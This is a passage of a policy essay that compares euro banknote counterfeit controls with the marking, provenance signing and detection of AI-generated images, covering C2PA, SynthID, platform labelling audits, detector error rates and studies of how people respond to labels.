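The table compares the imaging industry of 2004 with the two industries that could mark content now.

| | Imaging tools, 2004 | AI generators, 2026 | Cameras and phones, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies to persuade | A few large manufacturers | A few large services, plus anyone who publishes a model | A few large manufacturers |
| Who coordinates them | One group of central banks | Rival companies, with pressure from the EU | C2PA, a coalition of companies |
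| Value before others join | High, since each machine blocks copies by itself | Moderate, if the company offers a detector | Mainly to photographers who need proof |
| Way around it | Older or open-source software | An open-weight model | A device that doesn't sign |
| What a fake still has to get past | Other security features and a cashier | Often nothing | Often nothing, until viewers expect a signature |

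Many people generate content with whatever AI app is most convenient, and marking the output of the big services reaches them with little effort. It is worth doing for the same reason as blocking banknotes in Photoshop. Marking doesn't reach people who are willing to look for another tool. Counterfeiters in 2004 could also switch to open-source software, but they still had most of their work ahead of them, whereas a deceiver who switches to an open-weight model gets a finished product.

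Cameras and phones are the closer match, because few companies make them and a private individual can't easily build a substitute for a phone's sensor and secure chip. But the industry has no equivalent of the CBCDG, which paid for the technology, gave it away and negotiated for all the issuers at once. C2PA supplies a common standard, but it can't make Samsung sign ordinary photos, and no central bank is paying for the work. California's 2028 rule will put some pressure on manufacturers, though owners will be able to turn the marking off.

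A regulator might also focus on the websites that distribute models. A few of them host a large share of the open-weight models that people download, and they could refuse to list image generators that don't mark their output by default. This would help with newcomers who take the first model they find, but it would do little about copies that people already have or pass to one another directly. The websites would also have to test each model, because a developer could falsely claim that it adds a watermark.

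## Check marks where content circulates

A mark is useful only if somebody checks it. Shoppers often don't look at the notes they receive, so euro area law requires firms to check the notes they pass from one person to the next.

### The recirculation rule

Under EU law, a bank that takes in euro notes may not pay them out again until it has checked that they are genuine. The European Central Bank (2010) set out the procedure in Decision ECB/2010/14, which applies to all professional "cash handlers". According to the European Central Bank's *Banknote recirculation by credit institutions and other cash handlers*, these include companies that transport cash, as well as shops and casinos that give out notes through cash dispensers. A shop that gives a €10 note from the till as change has no such duty, but the next bank to receive the note will check it.

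A cash handler can check notes with a type of machine that a national central bank has tested, or have a trained employee examine them by hand. Notes that only a person has checked may normally go out over the counter but not into a cash dispenser. When a customer deposits notes in a machine, it sorts them as follows:

| What the machine finds | What happens to the note | What happens to the customer's money |
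|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise a euro note | The machine returns it | No credit |
| A security feature is missing or clearly wrong | The bank sends it to the authorities within 20 working days, with the customer's details | No credit |
| Some features are unclear, usually because of wear | The bank sends it for examination and stores the customer's details for eight weeks | The bank may credit it |
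| The note is genuine but worn | It goes back to the central bank | Credit |
| The note is genuine and in good condition | The bank may pay it out again | Credit |

The European Central Bank (2025) has since adjusted the procedure, because in some countries a high percentage of the suspect notes turned out to be genuine. National central banks may now let cash handlers run these notes through a second machine. A note that the second machine accepts still can't go straight back into circulation.

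Approval of a machine type lasts a year. The ECB publishes a list of approved types and removes any that can no longer detect every counterfeit known to the euro area's central banks. Inspectors may arrive unannounced and take samples of notes that a firm has processed. If they find a violation, the national central bank can forbid the firm from paying out the denomination concerned until it fixes the problem. The firms pay for all this, including adapting to new security features.

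The bank has this duty whether or not its customer knew a note was fake, and the duty arises again each time the note comes back. If every check caught 90 percent of fakes and the checks were independent, only one fake in 1,000 would get through three checks. In practice, a fake that gets past a machine once will probably get past the same type of machine again, so it matters that the central banks keep testing the machines against new counterfeits.

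### A signed photograph goes online

Social platforms, news sites and search engines are in a similar position to banks because they pass content between strangers. But a signed photograph changes in transit in ways that a banknote doesn't.

Suppose a newspaper receives a photo signed by the phone that took it. The newspaper's publishing software resizes the photo for different screens. The resized versions have different pixels, so the hash in the original manifest matches none of them. In its FAQ, IPTC therefore advises publishers to sign every version. The newspaper probably also uses a content delivery network (CDN), which stores copies of a site's images close to its readers. The CDN may compress the images again and discard their metadata to save bandwidth. Most CDNs can preserve metadata, but the newspaper may have to change the settings.

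Suppose the newspaper gets all this right, and a reader saves the picture and uploads it to a social platform. The platform has a complete file and can check the signature. It then makes its own compressed copies, and to preserve the history it has to sign a new manifest for them, as an editing program does. Platforms rarely do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists most upload routes, along with screenshots and re-encoding, as things that strip the record.

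When other users open the post, the app shows them a compressed copy. If the platform read the record during the upload, it may show a label from its own database next to the picture. Someone who downloads the picture gets a file with neither the record nor the label, so if they post it on a second platform, that platform has no signature to check. A watermark might have survived, but it only helps if the second platform checks for it.

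A banknote keeps its security features as it circulates, apart from wear, so the tenth bank to receive it can check it about as well as the first. A picture's provenance record can be lost at any transfer. If each platform preserved the record half the time, one picture in eight would still have it after three platforms.

### How many pictures have a record

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) measures how much metadata reaches the readers of news sites. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the software visits a list of publishers each month, takes up to 20 recent articles from each, and examines each article's lead picture. Using lead pictures should raise the amount of metadata found, because they are the most likely to have come from an agency with their credits intact.

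In the July 2026 run, 15 of 6,845 pictures (0.22 percent) had a C2PA record, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026). Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva, a design company, two. None of the signers was a camera maker or a news publisher. Two records failed the check. One had an expired certificate. The other had a valid signature, but the picture had changed after signing, which IPTC says content delivery networks typically cause.

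By 1 November the share had more than doubled, to 0.54 percent of 7,350 pictures, or about 40. But the increase is only about 25 pictures, and one publisher can contribute up to 20, so two publishers that started signing could account for nearly all of it.

At this level, a reader can learn almost nothing from a missing record. In the earlier example, where 20 percent of images were synthetic, the probability that an unsigned image is synthetic would rise from 20 percent to 20.1 percent if 0.54 percent of the genuine images were signed.

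The crawl collected only published pictures, so it can't show whether a publisher removed a picture's record or the picture never had one. Older kinds of metadata offer a clue, since news agencies have long added credits and captions to their photographs. In September 2026, 89.3 percent of the pictures had no embedded metadata, compared with 80 percent in a 2018 study by the watermarking company IMATAG. The two studies sampled pictures differently, but both suggest that publishing systems discard a lot of metadata. Widespread signing by cameras would therefore help readers little unless publishers also changed their systems.

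Publishers can start keeping metadata in their pictures. IMATAG found no credits in USA Today's pictures in 2019, whereas in 2026 IPTC found them in 74 to 95 percent, depending on the month. But over four runs in 2026, only nine publishers went from having no metadata to having some, while eighteen lost all of theirs.

### Which platforms label AI content

In October 2025, the Washington Post tested what happens to a marked video (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). Its reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had a Content Credential identifying it as AI-generated, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings.

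All eight platforms removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, and they had to click to see it in the video's description. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. The fact that all eight removed the record suggests that this was normal practice, though a single clip can't show how often a platform labels AI videos. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI videos, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

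Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about 33 percent. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), a commentary on the results, explains many of the remaining gaps. The table combines Indicator's results with these explanations.

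| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognised Google's and OpenAI's content, missed Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | Recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content, missed Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Recognised all of OpenAI's content, missed Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Recognised some of Meta's images, apparently doesn't read C2PA |

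Meta's tool marks images as AI-generated using an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. Google and OpenAI put the same information in a C2PA manifest, but use different versions of the standard. LinkedIn reads C2PA manifests and ignores the ordinary field. Pinterest reads both, but can't interpret Google's more complex manifest. Each platform therefore missed images from one of the three companies, which fits their identical scores of 67 percent.

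Most of these failures happened before recompression could matter. The file arrived with a statement that it was AI-generated, but the platform didn't look where the statement was stored. A platform that used both LinkedIn's and Pinterest's software would presumably have labelled nearly everything in the test. IPTC recommends that AI companies put the statement in both places.

Central banks try to prevent such mismatches by giving machine makers the technical details of a new banknote series before its release, and then testing the machines. Indicator's audits are the closest equivalent for platforms, but a journalist can't take a platform's software off an approved list. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator that regulators and researchers need to audit platforms regularly, because a feature a company has launched may not work.

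The audits were also fairly easy tests, because Indicator used tools from large companies and did not try to hide where the content came from. A perfect score would show that a platform recognises the opportunists' pictures, but not whether it recognises pictures from people who remove the marks or use an unmarked model.

TikTok has since joined C2PA's steering committee, in July 2026, and C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That figure includes labels based on watermarks and labels added by users, so it doesn't show how often TikTok reads Content Credentials. It also doesn't show how much AI content TikTok missed. If 3 billion were a third of all AI-generated items on TikTok, as in Indicator's small test, another 6 billion would have gone unlabelled.

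According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, Meta plans to label Instagram photos and videos that have a Content Credential from a camera, including those from Google's Pixel phones.

### Checks in search, browsers and a public detector

People can also check a picture themselves if a platform has failed to label it. In May 2026 Google added SynthID checks to Search, where users can ask whether an image was made with AI, and announced that Chrome would get them within weeks. The Gemini app, which already checked for SynthID, also began to check Content Credentials, and Google promised the same for Search and Chrome in the following months. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* now lists Gemini, Search and Chrome as places to check for the watermark.

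In October 2026 Google opened to the public a separate website for this purpose, the SynthID Detector. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a way to identify content from AI tools made by Google and its partners. It currently covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind says that Apple will follow soon. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that anyone who signs in can upload images, video or audio. For video and audio, the site shows which segments have the watermark.

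Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking, which makes it harder for attackers to use the site to test whether they have removed a watermark. Young and colleagues recommend additional safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens a watermark detector to the public. But Google's limits also prevent a newspaper or social platform from using the site to screen everything it receives. Google has a separate service for that, which it launched with selected business partners. The service also looks for content from other companies' models.

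All the public tools depend on someone suspecting a picture and choosing to check it. Rijo reports that, according to Google, people make a million such requests a day. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. Checking each of them once at that rate would take about 274 years. Most never need checking, but the fakes that work best are the ones nobody suspects. A bank's machine checks banknotes whether or not anyone suspects them.

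A browser can also check pictures automatically, as Digimarc's extension does for Content Credentials. A SynthID check is harder to automate because Google keeps the decoder secret. The browser would have to send every picture to Google, including private ones, or contain a copy of the decoder that attackers could reverse-engineer.

### Patience or overpromising

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote Content Credentials, argues in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that getting competing companies to agree on an open standard takes longer than developing a single product, but is the only way to make provenance last. It describes 2025 as a turning point, when Google's Pixel 10 brought signing to millions of people and C2PA began certifying products. On this view, it is too early to judge the system by how few pictures have a record.

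Some of the evidence supports this. Four of the five platforms in Indicator's audits improved within about five months, and Google began adding C2PA records more consistently.

Others think that the system's supporters have promised too much. The American research organisation RAND published a commentary called "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". *Digital Provenance*, a review of the technology by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites it as a warning against overstating what provenance systems can do for security. According to the marketing company Makeinfluence, RAND also addressed a common practice in which platforms use a file's record to add their own label and then remove the record.

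Part of this criticism concerns the standard itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the C2PA specifications fall short. According to Rubinlake's summary, their formal analysis, a mathematical examination of the protocols, found that C2PA doesn't achieve its claimed security goals. They warn that relying on it too soon may mislead users, platforms and policymakers. If they are right, wider adoption alone won't solve the problem, and platforms could make it worse by displaying badges that imply certainty.

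OpenAI's launch of Sora shows how a company can oversell a mark that works as designed. OpenAI listed Content Credentials among its safeguards and called them an "industry standard signature". The video file had a valid record when it left OpenAI, but The Washington Post found that none of the eight platforms passed the record on, so viewers there could not use it. OpenAI also offered developers a version of Sora that added neither the record nor the visible watermark.

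Delay is much easier to justify for signed photographs than for labels on AI content, because billions of people will need years to replace their phones and cameras. A platform that wants to label pictures from OpenAI, Google and Meta needs only to read marks already in the files. LinkedIn and Pinterest have each done this for two of the three companies. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. That may underestimate the work of maintaining such software for billions of uploads, but after two years of public promises, technical difficulty alone does not explain the delay.

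### What a bank loses and what a platform loses

A bank has its own reasons to check notes. If it spots a fake when a customer makes a deposit, the customer bears the loss. If it credits the customer and the central bank later rejects the note, the bank normally bears the loss. The recirculation rule adds the threat of a ban on paying out a denomination, and a bank that couldn't put €50 notes in its cash machines would have a serious problem.

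A platform loses nothing directly when it shows an unlabelled fake. The fake harms the people who believe it, but the post can attract views and advertising like any other. A label might reduce those views, and an incorrect label will annoy the person who posted the picture. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

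Platforms do benefit from reading marks. IPTC points out that a record from the tool that made a picture is more reliable than a guess made afterward, and that it can reduce moderators' work. A platform can benefit in these ways without showing users anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

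Platforms have less reason to preserve a picture's provenance record than to read it, because most of the benefit of preserving it goes to the next site the picture reaches, often a competitor. A platform that reads the record and then discards it is therefore acting in its own interest. Discarding metadata can also protect users, since ordinary camera data may include where someone took a picture.

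The cost of transmitting the record is probably not the main obstacle. If a picture gets a million views, sending a 20-kilobyte record each time would add 20 gigabytes of traffic, which costs 40 cents at 2 cents per gigabyte. The extra data could noticeably slow the loading of small preview images, but the platform could store the record once and send it only to people who ask for it. Young and colleagues similarly recommend that platforms validate and display manifests by default and let users download or explore the full details.

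The need to coordinate with other companies is also only a partial explanation. Google and Meta make AI generators and run some of the largest platforms, yet in the October 2025 audit both regularly failed to label content from their own tools. Meta also sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's AI tool apparently didn't add C2PA records to the images and videos it made. A bank that failed to recognise notes from its own central bank would soon be inspected.

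A rule modelled on the one for euro notes could require platforms to read every common kind of mark on upload, show users the result, and attach a new signed record to the copies they distribute. California law will require some of this from large platforms. A regulator could test compliance much as the ECB tests machines. It would regularly upload a set of marked files, including some the platforms haven't seen, and publish the scores.

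Such a duty could ensure that marks reach the people who see the content. But only about half a percent of news pictures have C2PA records, so a platform couldn't refuse unmarked pictures the way a bank refuses a note without a security thread.

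## Decide what a detected mark proves and who acts on it

A platform that reads marks also has to decide what to do when it finds one. Banks have detailed rules for the same problem. Their machines can't always tell a worn note from a counterfeit, so the euro rules treat unclear notes differently from suspicious ones.

### Suspect notes and unclear notes

An annex to the recirculation rule, *Classification and treatment of euro banknotes by customer-operated machines*, lists four categories: unrecognised objects (category 1), suspected counterfeits (2), notes that are "not clearly authenticated" (3) and genuine notes (4).

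The bank must hand over category 2 and category 3 notes, but it may credit the customer only for category 3. The machine keeps both kinds even if the customer cancels the deposit, so a forger can't test a note and take it back.

Cash dispensers must not pay out notes from categories 1, 2 or 3. If a dispenser puts all three categories in one tray, the bank must treat every note in it as a suspected counterfeit unless it can sort the notes again.

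Caution of this kind catches many genuine notes. An amendment by the European Central Bank (2019) let banks check category 3 notes by machine a second time, and the European Central Bank (2025) later allowed a second machine check for suspected counterfeits too. For category 3 notes, but not for suspected counterfeits, the second result replaces the first, so a note found genuine and fit can circulate again.

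The tests for approving machines are just as lopsided. According to the European Central Bank's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types*, a machine fails if it accepts a single test counterfeit as genuine. But a machine that customers operate can still pass if it fails to accept up to 1 percent of the genuine notes. It must put at least 90 percent of the counterfeits in category 2 or 3, and may return the rest as unrecognised objects.

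Suppose a machine doesn't accept 1 percent of genuine notes, the most the limit allows, and 14 of every million notes deposited are counterfeit. For every million notes deposited, it would fail to accept about 10,000 genuine notes and 14 counterfeits, so more than 99.8 percent of the notes it didn't accept would be genuine. Banks can tolerate this because the mistake is easy to correct. The customer gets the note back, or waits for the money while an expert examines it.

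### Room for an unclear result

A watermark detector can also have a middle category, such as the option to abstain in *SynthID-Image*. Google can limit both false alarms and missed marks by setting a separate threshold for each, but the detector then abstains on more pictures when the scores of marked and unmarked images overlap.

A damaged picture may be compatible with several of the hidden messages that Google uses. *SynthID-Image* suggests also abstaining in that case, and notes that the number of compatible messages is often a good sign of whether someone has tampered with the picture.

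These limits hold only for pictures that resemble the examples Google uses for comparison. If Google's unmarked examples included few heavily processed phone photos, for instance, the real false positive rate on such photos could be well above the intended one. When a problem appears after release, Google can add new examples without retraining the detector.

Establishing a very low false positive rate also takes many examples. With 9,999 unmarked images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/10,000, or 0.01 percent. To call a picture marked at a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, Google would need at least 99,999. An outside auditor would need to test about 300,000 unmarked images, with no false alarms, to be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below 0.001 percent. Users of the Gemini app get about ten image checks a day, according to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images,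 videos, and audio*, so this audit would take one user 82 years. Journalists can therefore find individual errors, but only Google, or an auditor with special access, can measure how common they are.

### A billion pictures

A detected mark is weaker evidence when a smaller share of the images checked are marked. Suppose a platform scans a billion images, 1 percent of which are marked. Its detector has a true positive rate of 99.7 percent, about what SynthID-O achieved after harsh everyday edits, and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It correctly detects 9.97 million of the 10 million marked images. It also reports a mark in 990,000 of the 990 million unmarked ones, so about 9 percent of its detections are wrong.

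With a false positive rate a hundred times lower, there would be 9,900 false alarms, and about 0.1 percent of all alarms would be wrong. The detector would probably miss more marks at this stricter threshold, but even if its true positive rate fell to 95 percent, it would find 9.5 million marked images. For a platform that labels images automatically, missing an extra 470,000 marks is probably better than mislabelling an extra 980,000 unmarked images.

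If a share *p* of images is marked, the true positive rate is *t* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are wrong is (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*). At the original rates, half the alarms would be wrong if one image in 1,000 were marked, compared with one alarm in 1,000 if half the images were marked.

The same detector is therefore much more reliable for a fact-checker who submits only pictures that already look suspicious than for a platform that scans everything. It would be even less reliable for someone who scanned the official photographs of every member of parliament, if few of those were marked.

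Human review can't make up for a poor false positive rate at this scale. Reviewers wouldn't know which alarms were false, so they would have to examine all 10.96 million. At five minutes each, that would keep about 500 people busy for a year. Fact-checking organisations handle far fewer cases. According to Newswav's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*, the British charity Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024, and in at least 27 by October 2025.

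These figures cover only accidental errors, not forged marks, whose number depends on how many people have a reason to make a real picture look synthetic.

### The politicians' pictures

In October 2026, about two weeks after Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images said they weren't made or edited with AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

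The update suggests that at least some of the alarms were wrong. Full Fact calls the images only "apparently real", since a politician may not know what an assistant or a phone app did to a picture before it went online. We also can't calculate the error rate from five errors without knowing how many unmarked pictures were checked. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce about five errors in 5,000 unmarked pictures, and one with a rate of 0.001 percent about five in 500,000.

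A politician whose real photograph gets a false AI label is in a worse position than a bank customer whose genuine note gets stuck in a machine, because the central bank can examine the note and settle the matter. The politician's denial does little to settle it, since someone who did use AI could also deny it. An original file signed by the camera would help, but few people have one.

Some wrong answers come from the tool that reports the check rather than from the watermark. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in Gemini's SynthID checks. Schenk uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one in each of four chats, varying the order and using both images and videos. Each time, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second, so it reported a watermark in some real files and none in some AI-generated ones. Google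 told Lead Stories in July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm this.

The Intercept (2026) had a similar experience that January when it tested a doctored picture the White House had posted on X. Gemini first reported that the picture had markers of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it gave the opposite answer.

A published false positive rate for the decoder does not cover faults like these. If a chatbot relays the wrong result in 1 percent of checks, lowering the decoder's error rate from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent barely improves the results people see. An auditor should therefore test the complete tool that people use, as central banks do when they test a complete sorting machine by feeding notes into it.

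### A true mark on a real photograph

A detector can also be right and still mislead people. According to Google, a detected SynthID watermark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of an image. That covers both an invented riot and a real photograph from which somebody removed a lamp post. The SynthID Detector's results can be less precise. GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) shows a video of a raccoon eating a sandwich with the verdict "This media was made with Google AI". The same wording would seriously mislead people about the photograph with the missing lamp post.

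Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* describes a press event photo shared by John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party. The writing on the signs was garbled, but news agency photos of a very similar scene showed clear text and a darker billboard. The party didn't directly say whether it had used AI. It told Full Fact that it had edited the picture quickly because bright sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". If that is true, an AI label on the whole picture would cast doubt on the people because of a change to the billboard.

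Google reports which parts of a video contain the watermark, but warns that the watermark may not run through all of each part. It can also report an unclear result, which can happen when a picture is too simple to hold a watermark or an edit is too small to leave a detectable one.

Text is harder still, because a watermark doesn't show whether the chatbot supplied the ideas or only the wording. Anthropic applies its watermark to all text that supported Claude models generate, in its coding tools and business services as well as in its chatbot. Anthropic says a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. A student who had Claude write an essay might get the same result as a student who had Claude translate one. So a university can't treat the mark as proof of cheating, even if the detector never makes a mistake.

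A failed signature check can also have an innocent cause. Gemini may report that Content Credentials are invalid because someone tampered with the file, but also because an editing program didn't update the record, the record follows a version of the standard older than 2.2, or the camera's software had a bug. The last three causes are more like wear on a genuine banknote than counterfeiting.

A check that finds no mark proves the least, because people can remove a watermark deliberately, and Google acknowledges that many alterations may also make one undetectable. On the same page, Google tells users that if Gemini doesn't detect SynthID, the image "wasn’t created or edited by Google AI", which is too strong a claim.

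A platform could use its own version of the euro categories:

| Result | What it supports | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A clear watermark across the picture | The company's AI probably generated or reworked it | Label it automatically and let the poster appeal |
| A clear watermark in one area | AI probably made or changed that area | Show which area |
| An unclear score | No conclusion | Add no label, and run another test if the picture matters |
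| A signed record that fails the check | Tampering, careless editing or a technical fault | Give the reason if known, and don't call it a forgery |
| No mark | Hardly anything | Don't describe the picture as real |

A detection result doesn't justify removing a post or accusing someone of deception, because even a correct mark doesn't show what someone is using the picture to claim or whether that claim is false. A bank that finds a suspect note passes it to an authority that decides whether it is counterfeit. Platforms have no such authority to turn to, so they need a quick appeal process with access to the AI company that applied the mark.

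### Looking for something rare

Many fakes never reach a machine that checks them, or have no mark for it to find, so people have to notice them without help.

Cashiers get very little practice at handling counterfeits. If 14 of every million notes were counterfeit, a cashier who handled 500 notes a day would receive one about every 143 working days. If the cashier also wrongly doubted one genuine note in 1,000, they would have about 71 awkward conversations with honest customers for each counterfeit received, so a shop might reasonably prefer a cashier who checked less.

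People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A fifth of the samples in the Bank of Canada's tests of simulated counterfeits were fake, so the tests probably overestimate how many fakes people would catch in a shop, where fakes are rarer. Unlike people searching a screen, however, cashiers have to touch each note anyway, and many of the cash handlers whom the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing interviewed had first noticed that a counterfeit felt wrong.

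People have no such help with images. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), 315 people classified 48 percent of a mix of real and synthetic faces correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Another 219 people, who were taught about common flaws in synthetic faces and told after each answer whether it was right, classified 59 percent correctly.

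A larger experiment at Microsoft covered more kinds of picture. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62 percent of the time. Image generators have improved since both experiments, so people would probably do worse with the latest pictures.

Cashiers learn what a genuine note looks and feels like, which stays the same until the central bank issues a new series. But people who learn to spot AI images mostly learn the mistakes of current generators, which the next version may not make. Google still advises users to look for odd hands and teeth, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. These checks can expose a careless fake, as the garbled signs in Swinney's photo show, but someone who relies on them may conclude that a picture without such flaws is real.

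Training people to use provenance tools should stay useful for longer. They could learn to open a picture's record, search for earlier copies and interpret a missing mark correctly. But this takes effort, and most people have little reason to make it.

### Who pays for a fake

People check money because accepting a fake can cost them its full value. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) builds a model on this incentive. In the model, counterfeiters decide whether to produce notes and how good to make them, and everyone else decides how carefully to check the notes they receive. Checking takes effort, and it takes more when the fakes are good.

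In the model, someone who accepts a fake loses money only if the next person notices it. Otherwise the fake passes to that person, who then faces the same risk. Suppose a share *k* of notes is fake, the receiver catches a fake with probability *c*, and the next person catches it with probability *d*. The receiver's expected loss on a note of value *V* is then *k*(1 − *c*)*dV*. More checking raises *c* and reduces the expected loss, so people check until the reduction no longer justifies the extra effort.

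Shoppers hardly look at their change because they lose so little by not checking. With realistic values of 14 in a million for *k* and one half for *d*, someone who never checks loses an average of 0.035 cents on each €50 note. If their time is worth €15 an hour, that loss is worth less than a tenth of a second of checking. If one note in 1,000 were fake, the loss would be 2.5 cents, or six seconds of their time. People therefore check more when counterfeits become common, which makes counterfeiting less profitable and helps to keep it down.

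In the model, counterfeiters also make better fakes of more valuable notes, but people check those notes so much more carefully that they catch a larger share of the fakes. Quercioli and Smith find that their predictions fit data that come largely from the Secret Service.

A person who shares a false image usually loses nothing. The image has no face value, and no bank will later confiscate it without compensation. A friend may embarrass the sharer by pointing out the mistake, but even that is unlikely if few people check. In the model, *V* and *d* are both close to zero, so almost any effort to check the image is too much. Unlike a counterfeit note, the image may also bring the sharer attention or please political allies.

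The incentive to check doesn't rise as fakes become more common, either. If half of all dramatic news pictures were synthetic, people would still lose nothing by sharing one. The harm would fall mainly on those who believed the pictures and on the people shown in them.

Some recipients do have money at stake. An insurer that pays €2,000 on the strength of a photo of a damaged car loses €2,000 if the photo is fake. If 1 percent of such claims relied on fake photos, checking every claim would save the insurer money as long as each check cost less than €20 and the checks caught every fake. Banks that verify customers by video and newspapers that depend on their reputation are in a similar position. All of them have good reason to insist on signed originals and pay for forensic checks, even if no law requires it.

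For everyone else, checking has to take almost no effort, or somebody else has to do it. A detector that requires people to save a picture, open another website and sign in will mostly attract people who are already suspicious. Viewers can read a label beside the picture with almost no effort, which is the main argument for putting labels on platforms.

### How people respond to labels

Even a correct label can change people's beliefs in ways its designers didn't intend. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, showing them true and false claims with either AI-generated or human-made images.

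Participants found false claims less credible when the accompanying AI image was labelled, but they also found true claims less credible, as though the label applied to the claim itself. Labelling AI images also made false claims with human-made images more credible. Participants seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that they could trust the post.

That last effect is a serious problem, because most visual misinformation pairs real pictures with false captions, according to the human rights organisations that Collomosse and Parsons cite. Labelling AI images can't expose these pictures and may make them more convincing, along with synthetic pictures whose makers removed the mark. Signing genuine photographs could have the opposite effect, since Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned content as signatures become common.

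A label may make little difference to how persuasive a text is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages As AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI expert wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds. This isn't necessarily a failure of judgement, since an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. But it means that a label won't protect people from the kind of manipulation that worried Dennett.

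In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that a warning didn't fully cancel the effect of a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, even though footage of an event that never happened has no value as evidence. Taking such a video down, or showing the warning before it plays, might work better than a caption underneath.

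False or misunderstood results can do the most harm when they discredit real footage. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, describes a real video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café. A forensic classifier from the company Hive rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. Social media users then presented the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Comparisons with other images and videos from the same café confirmed that the video was real.

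A score such as 96.9 percent depends on what the classifier's makers assumed about how common fakes are. Suppose the score was accurate for a collection in which half the videos were synthetic. If only 1 percent of the videos in circulation were synthetic, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 24 percent. Few people who see a screenshot of the result will make that adjustment, so a detector for the public should describe its findings in words instead of giving such percentages. A watermark detector could start a similar rumour if someone used AI to sharpen a real video and the tool added an accurate mark.

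In August 2026, Google announced that users could remove the visible watermark from its AI content, while the invisible SynthID watermark would stay (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The visible mark had done little to prevent deception, and some viewers may have trusted pictures without it too readily.

But the visible mark was the only one people could see without a tool, and it worked on opportunists who never thought to remove it. Once those users choose pictures without the mark, viewers will learn that a picture came from Google's AI only if they check it or the platform labels it. In Indicator's test that March, the platforms labelled between 14 and 67 percent of the AI content.

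## Collect fakes and examine them

By comparing a counterfeit note with other fakes, the police and the central bank may be able to work out who made it, how its maker imitated the security features and which machines might accept it.

### From the till to the laboratory

In Canada, every counterfeit note that is passed and later detected goes to one office, the National Anti-Counterfeiting Bureau of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The RCMP's *Suspected Counterfeit Bank Notes and Forged Payment Cards* describes the process. A shop or bank fills in a form with whatever it knows about where the note came from and when staff first detected it, then gives the form and the note to the local police. The police send both to the bureau in Ottawa, which accepts notes only from police forces and only with a case number.

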